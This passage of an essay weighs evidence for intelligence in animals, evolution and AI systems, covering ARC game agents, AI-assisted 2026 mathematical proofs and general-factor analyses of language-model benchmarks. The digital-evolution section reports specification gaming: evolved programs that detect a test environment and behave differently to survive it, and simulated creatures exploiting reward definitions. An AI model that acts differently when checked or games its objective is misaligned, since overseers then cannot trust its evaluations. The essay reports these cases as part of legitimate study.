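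In March 2026 Mitchell told an interviewer that dealing with novelty requires models of the world and the ability to draw analogies (Riley 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). She didn't think language models had that capacity yet. The leading models then scored below 1 per cent on the games, which fitted her view. Astra's results six months later count against it, at least for small artificial worlds whose rules a player can discover in a few minutes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that a test built on one class of puzzle measures aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence. For example, a person might pick up these games at once but take years to learn how to calm a frightened child.

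### Learning before a task and learning during it

A language model learns in two ways. During training, a procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model. In ordinary use these numbers stay fixed, but the model can still take account of what it has read and done so far in the conversation. For example, if you teach it the rules of a card game you have just invented, it can play. When the conversation ends, the model keeps nothing from it unless some software saves a record.

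An entry in the 2026 competition is a clear example of learning during a task. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that try a few actions, form a hypothesis about a game's rules and test it. They record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files they can consult later. Nobody trains the model on the test games. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard for the third version.

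A model can also learn during a task by adjusting its weights. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small model trained from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles, including the examples from the test puzzles but not the answers to those puzzles. Training takes an hour and a half on one graphics card. The important difference is therefore between what a system learned before it met the task and what it learned afterwards, wherever it stores the result.

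Chollet's measure counts whatever a system learned before the task as prior knowledge. Astra may learn a game in 30 moves, but it has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Vakde's model solves fewer than half as many puzzles as the leading models, but it starts with almost no prior knowledge, so it may well be more efficient. People also start with a great deal, from evolution and from years of handling objects. Nobody knows how to measure prior knowledge, so the ARC scores can show that a system learns quickly from where it starts, but not how it would score on Chollet's full measure.

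Chen and colleagues deny that the amount of training matters. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, they respond to the objection that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays just as well as one who took one year.

This shows how good the two players are now. A team captain choosing a player for Saturday's match has no reason to prefer the quick learner. But if the captain wants to know who would be better at a new game by next summer, the difference between one year and ten matters a lot. Chollet's measure is meant to help with that kind of prediction.

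The reply has more force on the question of whether a system is intelligent at all. Nobody would say the slower chess master doesn't think, so slow learning alone can't show that a language model doesn't. The reply is less helpful as an argument that the model does think. We know both masters learned chess by thinking about it, because they are people, but the dispute is about whether the model's training involved anything comparable.

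Elisa Freschi, commenting on the article, argues that the best explanation for the difference in data is that a baby recognises a pattern while a model learns only through quantity. But a system that needs a million examples to find a pattern may still have found it. Finding out would require testing it on cases that the examples don't cover.

Someone can also still think after losing much of the ability to learn. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, who had severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of facts or events. Scoville and Milner reported in *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957) that he scored 112 on an intelligence test, above the average of 100. He could still keep a problem in mind while he worked on it. His case suggests that thinking does not require permanent learning, though it may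 require being able to use new information for a few minutes.

### Slime moulds and pea plants

If learning were enough for intelligence, some very simple organisms might be intelligent. *Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould, a single cell that can grow large enough to cover a plate and has no nervous system. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, tested whether it could learn to ignore something harmless. Each slime mould had to cross a bridge of jelly to reach food. For some, the bridge contained quinine or caffeine, which slime moulds avoid but which was harmless at that concentration. A control group had a plain bridge.

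At first the slime moulds were slow to cross the bitter bridges. They crossed faster each day, and by the sixth day they behaved much like the control group. After two days without the bitter substance, they became reluctant again. This pattern is called habituation. Slime moulds used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa. This counts against the simpler explanation of tiredness or damage, because a general loss of sensitivity would have affected their response to both substances.

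Later work suggests how such a memory might operate. Boussard and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, habituated slime moulds to salt and found that they had absorbed it. Untrained slime moulds that were made to absorb salt for two hours showed the same tolerance, so the salt inside the cell apparently acted as the memory. This still counts as adaptation, though by a very simple process.

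The evidence for learning in plants is weaker. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano and colleagues (2016) grew pea seedlings at the base of Y-shaped tubes. For three days, air from a fan signalled where blue light would appear. For some seedlings the light came from the same arm as the air, and for others from the opposite arm. The researchers then turned on the fan without the light. Untrained seedlings all grew towards the arm where they had last had light. Of the trained seedlings, 62 per cent in the same-arm group and 69 per cent in the opposite-arm group grew towards the arm where the fan predicted light. This would be conditioning, in which an organism learns that one event signals another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound meant food.

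Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants, and whoever judged the direction of growth didn't know how each plant had been trained. *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (Markel, 2020) reports that the fan had no such effect. Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel's set-up was unsuitable for detecting the learning. They may be right, but until somebody else reproduces the original result, there is little reason to rely on it.

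Even if the peas did learn, they might not be intelligent. Habituation weakens a response the organism already had, and conditioning attaches an existing response to a new signal. Neither involves working out an unfamiliar problem. Chollet's measure could give a slime mould a small positive score if the tasks all involved crossing unpleasant bridges, but a score close to zero for any broad range of tasks. Coelho Mollo could count habituation as adaptive behaviour and still place the slime mould below his threshold, because it shows so little generality. Fridland's view seems to need a similar restriction on which kinds of learning count.

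The same restriction is necessary for machines. Some household thermostats record when people turn the heating up or down and then start to do it for them. A thermostat like this may need only a week to adapt to its owners. It has learned something that the simple thermostat never could, but it can use the information only to switch the heating on and off.

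## What a new solution rules out

A system that solves a problem in a way nobody showed it can't have been repeating an answer, so its success rules out at least one unintelligent explanation. Repetition does explain the behaviour of a thermostat that learns its owners' habits, because it only does what they have already done. Whether other unintelligent explanations remain depends on what was new about the solution and to whom it was new.

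In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has ever had before. A girl who works out for herself why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has had to do much the same thinking as the first person who did so, more than two thousand years ago. Anyone judging her intelligence should therefore ask whether the idea was new to her, not whether it was new to everyone.

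Language models learn from a large share of what people have written. A solution missing from that text may still be familiar to a model that came across it while practising on similar problems.

| What the solution is new to | What that rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own history | Repeating something it learned or did before | An inherited routine |
| The training data | Copying an answer from the data | A small change to an answer in the data |
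| Human knowledge | Copying from anyone, including a hidden helper | Calculation, search or a lucky combination |

A new answer can come from an old method, as when Deep Blue applied its usual procedure to a position that had never arisen. A new answer is therefore stronger evidence of intelligence when no procedure for reaching it existed in advance.

### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

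Turing discussed this objection in 1950. He argued that the evidence Lovelace had gave her no reason to expect machines to originate anything, but that they might do so anyway. He asked how anyone who says machines never do anything really new could be sure that their own original work had not grown out of what they were taught. He also rejected the claim that machines never surprise us, saying that they often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly.

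Surprise is weak evidence by itself, since a shuffled pack of cards can surprise people. Turing's better point was that people wrongly assume they know everything that follows from the facts they know. An engineer can write every rule a machine follows without knowing what the rules will produce.

Turing also compared a mind to a pile of uranium. In a small pile, a neutron from outside starts a reaction that soon dies away, but above a critical size the reaction keeps growing. He thought most people respond to an idea with less than one idea of their own, while a few respond with a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be made to do the same. On this view, everyone's ideas depend partly on what they were given, and the interesting quantity is how much they add. Experimenters can control what an animal is given.

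### Pigeons that moved a box

During the First World War, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler fixed a banana out of reach of some chimpanzees and left a box some distance away. One of them, Sultan, paced about, stopped at the box, pushed it towards the banana, climbed up and jumped. He was eating the banana only a few seconds after he had paused at the box. Köhler thought the suddenness was a sign of insight.

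In *"Insight" in the Pigeon* (1984), Robert Epstein and colleagues gave pigeons the same problem after controlling what the birds had learned. In some sessions, the pigeons learned to push a box towards a green spot that the researchers kept moving. In others, they learned to climb on a fixed box and peck a small model banana above it. They also learned that jumping at the banana brought no reward. Nobody trained them to push the box under the banana.

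In the test, the banana hung out of reach and the box was elsewhere. The birds first looked from one to the other and stretched towards the banana. Then they pushed the box towards it, stopped underneath, climbed up and pecked the banana. To an observer who knew nothing about their training, this would have looked much like what Köhler saw.

The control groups had learned only some of these skills. Birds that could climb and peck but had never learned to push didn't solve the problem. Birds that had learned to push, but not towards a target, moved the box around aimlessly.

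Epstein explained the solution without assuming that the bird plans. When a bird can't reach the banana, other things it has learned to do in that chamber become more likely, including pushing. It pushes the box towards the banana because that is now the most interesting target in sight. When the box arrives underneath, the bird sees what it saw in its climbing lessons, so it climbs. Robert Cook and Catherine Fowler repeated the experiment in 2014, and only one of their three pigeons solved the problem in a similar way. When they moved the box to interfere with the usual pushing, the birds showed no sign of knowing why the box's position mattered.

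Chimpanzees need suitable experience too. In 1945 Herbert Birch put food beyond the reach of six young chimpanzees and gave them a stick they could use as a rake. Only two got the food, and one of those had often used sticks before. After three days of playing with sticks, all six solved the problem quickly. Their solution could still be intelligent, since no animal can combine skills it doesn't have, but an observer has to know what an animal could already do before judging how much of its solution was new.

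### Betty's hook

A species has a history too, as researchers discovered after an experiment with a New Caledonian crow called Betty. *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik, 2002) describes a test of whether Betty and another crow, Abel, would choose a hooked wire over a straight one to lift a small bucket of food from the bottom of a tube. In one trial Abel took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight one into a hook and lifted out the bucket. When the researchers offered only straight wire, she did it again in nine out of ten trials, usually by wedging one end and pulling the other sideways with her beak. Her only known experience with anything similar was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier.

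Although the wire was new to Betty, she may have bent twigs before, so she may not have invented hook-bending on the spot as she seemed to. In *Tool Bending in New Caledonian Crows*, Christian Rutz and colleagues (2016) gave natural plant stems to crows they had just caught in the wild, and several bent them. The birds held a stem under their feet or wedged it in a hole and bent it with their beaks, much as Betty had done with the wire. Betty also came from the wild, so nobody knows whether she had bent twigs before anyone filmed her.

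Gilestro would be suspicious of this kind of revision, and complains that critics explained away each new result about crows, first as instinct, then as conditioned reflex, then as a special adaptation. Rutz and colleagues had a better reason for theirs, because they had watched crows bending things. Their finding removes the argument that Betty must have understood hooks because nothing else could have led her to bend the wire. It doesn't show that she had no understanding, and wild crows may also understand what they are doing.

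Two other results are harder to explain as a fixed routine. Weir and Kacelnik later gave Betty strips of aluminium, which she had to bend for some tasks and straighten for another. She soon found new ways to handle them, although she sometimes probed with the wrong end. A fixed habit of bending would not have led her to straighten a strip. Captive rooks have also bent wire into hooks to lift a bucket. Wild rooks aren't known to use tools, so an inherited tool-bending routine is a much less likely explanation in their case. However, the captive rooks had used ready-made hooks first.

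Failing at such a task is weak evidence that someone cannot think. Sarah Beck and colleagues (2011) gave children a similar bucket and a pipe cleaner. Hardly any of the three- to five-year-olds thought of making a hook, but nearly all could make one after an adult showed them how.

In the bumblebee experiment by Loukola and colleagues (2017), the observer bees' history was unusually clear. The demonstrator rolled the furthest ball to the target only because the researchers had glued down the two nearer ones, and the observers never found this out by trying to move them. Yet they later mostly chose the nearest ball, even when its colour differed from the demonstrated ball's. They had learned something about the result, a ball at the target, and could then achieve it by a shorter route. The improvement was small, and bees may simply prefer to work with the nearest suitable object, but neither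 the demonstrator nor the researchers had shown it to them.

### New designs without a designer

Natural selection is the clearest case against inferring thought from new solutions, because it has produced eyes, wings and echolocation without anyone thinking about them. Organisms vary, and the features of those that leave more offspring become more common. Over many generations, this leads to solutions that no organism had before.

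Engineers use the same process in software. A program generates random candidate designs, scores them, copies the best with small random changes and repeats this for many generations. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected cases in which the results astonished the people who had set the process going:

- Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for moving fast. He expected them to evolve walking or wriggling, but some became tall, stiff towers that simply fell over and picked up speed on the way down.
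- Researchers looked for ways in which a six-legged robot could walk with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. They assumed that some contact was unavoidable. The process came up with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, with its feet in the air.
- Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he paused them, tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed those that reproduced too quickly. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing when they received the inputs that marked the test environment, and so survived it.

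Random changes produced organisms that responded to the test inputs in various ways, and Ofria's own procedure deleted those that did not respond this way. No part of the process considered what the test was for, even though the solution was new to the organisms, the software and Ofria, and we would call it cunning if a person did the same.

Selection can't favour a part because it will be useful later, whereas a planner can start with a step that is worthless until the whole plan is complete. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded digital organisms for performing a complicated logical operation. When the organisms also earned rewards for simpler operations, 23 of 50 populations evolved the complicated one. When only the complicated one earned a reward, none of 50 did. Some of the successful lineages passed through harmful mutations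 on the way, so not every step has to be an improvement.

### Whether evolution learns

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, argue that evolution has more in common with learning than this picture suggests. One formal similarity is easy to see. If $p_i$ is the share of a population that carries variant $i$, $w_i$ is the average number of surviving offspring of its carriers, and $\bar w$ is the average for the whole population, then the variant's share in the next generation is

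$$p_i' = p_i \times \frac{w_i}{\bar w}.$$

Selection changes the shares of variants just as a Bayesian reasoner changes the probabilities of hypotheses. Suppose 10 per cent of a population carries a variant, and carriers leave three offspring each while everyone else leaves one. The average is 1.2, so the variant's share rises to 0.1 × 3 / 1.2, or 25 per cent. Bayes' rule likewise raises a hypothesis's probability from 10 to 25 per cent if the evidence is three times as likely under that hypothesis as under its rival.

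Watson and Szathmáry's more interesting claim is that past selection can shape which new variants arise. Genes affect one another during development, and selection can change those effects. If long left legs have only ever been useful together with long right legs, organisms may evolve so that a single mutation lengthens both. Mutations are still random, but their effects now tend towards combinations that worked in the past. Merav Parter, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2008) found this in simulations of evolving circuits. They repeatedly changed the goal, but always built it from the same smaller tasks. The circuits then adapted more quickly to a new goal if it was another combination of those tasks.

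In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins gives the standard reason for denying that natural selection is anything like a mind, which is that it doesn't plan and has no purpose or foresight. Watson and Szathmáry can accept all three points, because learning doesn't need foresight either. A learner uses the past, and what it has learned helps if the future is similar.

A harder problem for them is to say what learns. A rat that learns changes its own behaviour. In evolution, an organism keeps more or less the genes it was born with, and the make-up of the population changes. The mathematics makes it reasonable to call the population a learner, but it is less clear that a population has behaviour of its own, let alone a goal. Selection doesn't direct organisms towards wings or anything else, so there is no goal that an experimenter could make worthless to see whether the process stopped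 pursuing it.

Even if evolution learns, that doesn't show that it thinks, just as learning wasn't enough to show that slime moulds think. Someone who holds that the right behaviour is enough for intelligence could also accept that evolution has a little intelligence, which works extremely slowly. Anyone else has to conclude that a solution can be brilliant and new to the whole world without any thought behind it. An observer who wants to infer intelligence from novelty therefore has to show that the solution didn't come from blind variation and selection.

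### A proof and an algorithm

In November 2026 AI systems produced new mathematics that makes this problem pressing. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains it by comparing the primes with random numbers. Suppose each whole number *x* had a probability of 1/ln *x* of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Under the hypothesis, the actual number of primes up to *n* differs from the number expected on this assumption by not much more than √*n*. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, about 130 fewer than expected, and √*n* is 1,000.

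On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein reports separate checks that also found no errors in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

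Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge was working to combine two very different ideas that had appeared together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He wrote that after this, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

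He gave one example for mathematicians. The proof adapts an older argument by Sergei Stepanov, which solved a related problem using solutions that count several times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated solutions. Alpöge and Claude's work led to the idea of imitating them with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that the chain should have √*X* links for primes up to *X*, or a thousand links for primes up to a million.

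The humans did less in the other case. Given a map of towns and a price for each possible cable between two of them, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects every town. Finding one is easy, but computer scientists wanted a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) provided one on 23 November. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this had been a huge open problem for decades and that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it.

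He quotes the three researchers as saying that an OpenAI model, 6.2 Astra, generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers carefully checked the result, then simplified and clarified it. They had also chosen the problem and recognised that the answer was worth checking.

The improvement makes almost no difference in practice, because the best earlier method that made no random choices was slower only by a factor that stays below five for any network that could physically exist. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method and proved that it was as fast as any possible one, to within a constant factor, although they couldn't say how fast that was. If the new method works only by comparing prices, as theirs does, then theirs also runs in linear time, and it was in print for 24 years before anyone could prove that.

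### What remains once recall is impossible

Neither system can have found its result in its training data, because the result wasn't there. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a long draft of a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shown it to others some months earlier. But Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has several problems, so a leaked copy would not explain a finished proof that takes a different route.

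Recombination is a more serious possibility. The proof uses much published mathematics, and Rubinstein has begun cataloguing the results it relies on. But people make discoveries by recombination too. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson read in some medical papers that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and in others that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which leaves fingers cold and white, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Nobody seemed to have connected the two, so he suggested fish oil as a treatment. His idea was clever even though every fact he used had already been published.

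Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao saying in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. So if the proof turns out only to connect known ideas, that would not make it less impressive than what Tao had in mind. Williams adds that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet what new ideas it contains.

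"Recombination" also doesn't explain how anyone finds the right combination. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and there are 1,000 known results to choose from at each step. That makes 1,000<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>60</sup>, possible sequences, nearly all useless. Henri Poincaré, who wrote about his own discoveries in the early 1900s, thought that mathematical invention was largely a matter of choosing among combinations, and that a good mathematician hardly ever considers the useless ones.

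Some of the AI results don't look like rearrangements of known parts. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports Moshkovitz's first reactions to a proof by OpenAI of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, said the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the standard ones. She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI. She sent these messages the evening the paper came out, so she may change her mind about how new the code is.

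### Search with a checker

A critic can answer that a machine doesn't need to choose well if it can try enough things and test each one. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, argues that AI has changed fields such as mathematics because they have plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right and wrong answers. On this view, the proof would come from something like natural selection, with Lean removing the failures.

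Trial and error alone can't explain how a system finds a solution among 10<sup>60</sup> possible sequences. A computer that had checked a trillion sequences a second since the Big Bang would have got through about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup>, a negligible fraction of them. Selection can find a solution among so many only when partial progress is rewarded. A combination lock with 20 dials and 1,000 positions on each shows why. If each dial clicks at the right position, you need at most 20,000 tries, but if nothing clicks until all 20 are right, you could need as many as 10<sup>60</sup>.

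Lean can check whether a step in a proof is valid, but not whether it helps to complete the proof, so something else has to judge which valid steps look promising. In a long proof, many of those steps have no value except as parts of the finished argument, the same situation in which Lenski's digital organisms got stuck.

A model could have learned to make such judgements by practising on easier problems and finding out which kinds of step led to a solution. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to work for anything "you can definitely test". But it is hard to see why learning a sense of what is likely to work should count against a system's intelligence. Mathematicians learn theirs in a similar way, and they also try things and discard most of them. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that all creative thought depends on generating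 ideas blindly and keeping the ones that survive a test. He may have exaggerated how blind the process is, but if search with checking ruled out intelligence, much human thinking would not count as intelligent either.

The amount of searching still matters, because a system that tries ten well-chosen approaches shows better judgement than one that tries ten million, even if both find the same proof. A reader can't tell from the finished proof which of these happened, just as nobody could tell from Deep Blue's winning move that the program had looked at millions of others. To find out, the reader would need a record of the failed attempts, including those on problems the systems never solved. A list of successes could also be misleading if the machines were solving problems that happened to suit them. This is less of a worry with the Riemann hypothesis than with most problems because, as Yudkowsky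 points out, people had named it for decades as the result to watch for.

### How much came from the mathematician

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but denies that AI produced it alone. He argues that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, shaped the work over months, and that current AI could not have done it without him. Marcus takes this as a reason to deny that artificial general intelligence has arrived.

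He is right that typing "solve Riemann" would probably not have been enough, and some of the intelligence in the proof is clearly Alpöge's. But needing help doesn't show that a system can't think. Doctoral students rely on their supervisors to suggest promising problems, and most mathematicians could not have proved the hypothesis with any amount of guidance. Human guidance could explain the result by itself only if it included the steps that were hard to find. In Block's story of Jones and the two grandmasters, the grandmasters supplied every move. Alpöge can't have supplied every step of the proof, since he released it before he had mastered all the mathematics in it.

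Khanna, Putterman and Song's algorithm is even harder to explain this way. If their account is accurate, the people involved contributed hardly any of the main ideas, and nobody else had the answer to pass on.

We could learn more by asking the systems to do more with what they found. A student who has copied a proof usually can't shorten it, explain it or adapt it to a slightly different problem. Rubinstein reports that five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, and that the shorter version passed all the checks. Explaining the proof is going more slowly. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. His second draft is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. Aaronson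 thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas, which he expects to take years.

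## Whether broad success points to one underlying property

The AI systems that produced new mathematics in November 2026 also write software, hold conversations and learn unfamiliar games. Chen and colleagues base their case for general intelligence on this kind of breadth. A single ability might explain all these successes, but so might a large collection of separate ones. Psychologists have debated the same question about people for more than a century.

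In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in Classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and ability to tell notes apart. Children who did well at one tended to do well at the others. He reported correlations between 0.40 and 0.83, where 1 means one score predicts the other perfectly and 0 means it doesn't help predict the other. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. Researchers have found similar patterns in dogs, orangutans and deer, and *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (2024) extends the search to insects.

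Spearman explained the pattern with a one-factor model:

$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + s_i$$

- $x_i$ is a person's score on test $i$, on a scale where the average is 0 and the variance is 1.
- $g$ is the person's level of the general factor, on the same scale.
- $\lambda_i$ is the test's loading, which is how strongly its scores depend on the general factor.
- $s_i$ is the part of the score that is specific to that test, including luck on the day.

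If the specific parts are uncorrelated with $g$ and with one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on $g$. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a puzzle test with a loading of 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its scores that $g$ accounts for, which is 64 per cent for the vocabulary test and 36 per cent for the puzzle test.

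The model also makes a riskier prediction. For any four tests,

$$r_{12}\, r_{34} = r_{13}\, r_{24},$$

where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, because both sides equal the product of all four loadings. Positive correlations alone would not guarantee this. Spearman found roughly this pattern in his data and took it as a sign of one common cause, which he later compared to mental energy.

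### The same correlations without a general ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson generated test scores by throwing dice and got Spearman's pattern without including a general factor. If the mind has 1,000 small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random 500, any two tests share about 250, half of what each uses, so they correlate at about 0.5. One general factor with loadings of 0.71 gives the same correlation, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

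The match is not a coincidence of these numbers. If there are $N$ small abilities and test $i$ uses a fraction $p_i$ of them, the correlation between two tests is on average about

$$\frac{N p_i p_j}{\sqrt{N p_i}\,\sqrt{N p_j}} = \sqrt{p_i}\,\sqrt{p_j}.$$

This is again the product of one number for each test, so Spearman's prediction about four tests also holds approximately. A psychologist who analysed Thomson's scores would report a strong general factor. A person's level of that factor would summarise how good their small abilities were overall, much as average income summarises a country's incomes without causing them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, therefore separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that produces it.

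In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. A child who reads well can learn more arithmetic from a textbook, and a child who is good at arithmetic can follow more of what they read. If $K_i$ is the level that ability $i$ would reach without help, and $M_{ij}$ is how much it gains from ability $j$, the abilities settle at

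$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j.$$

If just two abilities help each other with equal strength $M$, and their unaided levels are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between their final levels is $2M/(1+M^2)$. This reaches 0.5 when $M$ is about 0.27.

The three models can agree about the correlations and still disagree about what would happen if someone improved one part of the system.

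| Explanation | What produces a correlation of 0.5 | Effect of improving one specific skill |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | Loadings of 0.71 | Scores on other tests stay the same |
| Thomson's small abilities | Each test uses half of them | Tests that use the improved abilities go up, and others do not |
| Mutualism | $M$ = 0.27, with two abilities | Other abilities grow as well, given time |

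Such experiments are slow and difficult with children. Developers could run a similar experiment on a language model by giving one copy extra training in chemistry and comparing it with the original on law or poetry.

### Factor analyses of language models

Ilić and Gignac began with public results for 3,862 language models and discarded 85 per cent of the models, mostly because they were too similar to others. They compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. They had expected four narrower factors but found only one, a mixture of reading and knowledge.

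The length and similarity of the tests partly explain why models' scores correlate more strongly than people's. One test had 10,042 questions, and models don't get tired, so chance had little effect on their scores. On the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the tests covered spatial ability, and similar tests correlate more.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors rather than one across 29 models and 27 tasks. Larger studies since then have mostly found one dominant factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used 19 difficult reasoning and language tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used ten standard benchmarks, all with loadings above 0.76. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, but only 19 had results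 on all five of the main tests.

| Study | Models | Tests | What the largest factor or component explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that the tests share |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variance |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable, because Kearns's figure excludes whatever is specific to each test, and Krakauer's method does not account separately for measurement error.

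A dominant factor still leaves some patterns in the scores unexplained. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a general factor, but after accounting for it, a test of everyday common sense and a test of avoiding popular falsehoods were still negatively correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension fits the scores on 39 benchmarks very well. It also identifies a second, much weaker dimension, which it names after Anthropic's Claude models.

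Krakauer also calculated how many unrelated tests a set of tests is worth. If $v_k$ is the variance along each component of the scores, the answer is

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_k v_k\right)^2}{\sum_k v_k^2}.$$

The effective number of independent tests would be 5 if five tests were unrelated and 1 if they all ranked models identically. For the five main tests, it was about 1.2. This gives some support to critics who suspect that a long list of benchmark successes is one success counted many times. The support is limited because the figure describes how similarly the tests rank models, not how likely an unthinking system would be to pass them all.

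### What else could make a model good at everything

Pooling old and new models can by itself create a general factor. Suppose two models from 2023 score 30 and 50 in mathematics, and 50 and 30 in history. Two models from 2025 score 70 and 90 in mathematics, and 90 and 70 in history. In each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at history, yet the correlation between mathematics and history scores across all four models is 0.6. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will differ on almost any task.

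Krakauer tested this by subtracting the general improvement over time from each score. The largest component then explained 77 per cent of the variance instead of 90, so this improvement is only part of the explanation. He also suggests that models have begun to specialise, because on a set of four tests the figure fell from 92 per cent for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent for those released after September 2024. But the later figure comes from four models, too few to conclude much.

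Model size may also explain part of the correlation between tasks, because larger models, which have more adjustable numbers, generally do better on everything. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size leaves much of the correlation unexplained.

Kearns nevertheless argues that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for size, and shows that it breaks up in a model that takes size into account. That model also rescales the scores, in essence replacing a score $b$ with

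$$\log\frac{b-c}{1-b},$$

where $c$ is the score from guessing. If guessing gives 25 per cent, a rise from 90 to 95 then counts for more than a rise from 50 to 55. When Kearns rescaled the scores without including size, the dominant factor still broke up, into factors explaining 41, 37 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. So allowing for size is not what broke it up. The number of large factors seems to depend partly on the units in which one measures success.

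Larger models may succeed more broadly because size gives them more of some general ability, just as a bigger engine makes a car faster on every road by giving it more power. If so, size and general ability are not rival explanations, and subtracting the effect of size removes part of what the researcher was looking for.

Shared training data is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and a model trained on more and better text could improve at law, medicine and history simply because it had learned more about each, just as a pupil can get better marks in every subject by studying longer. Ilić and Gignac call this possibility "achievement" and leave open whether their factor reflects achievement or intelligence.

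### A general factor among machines that play only games

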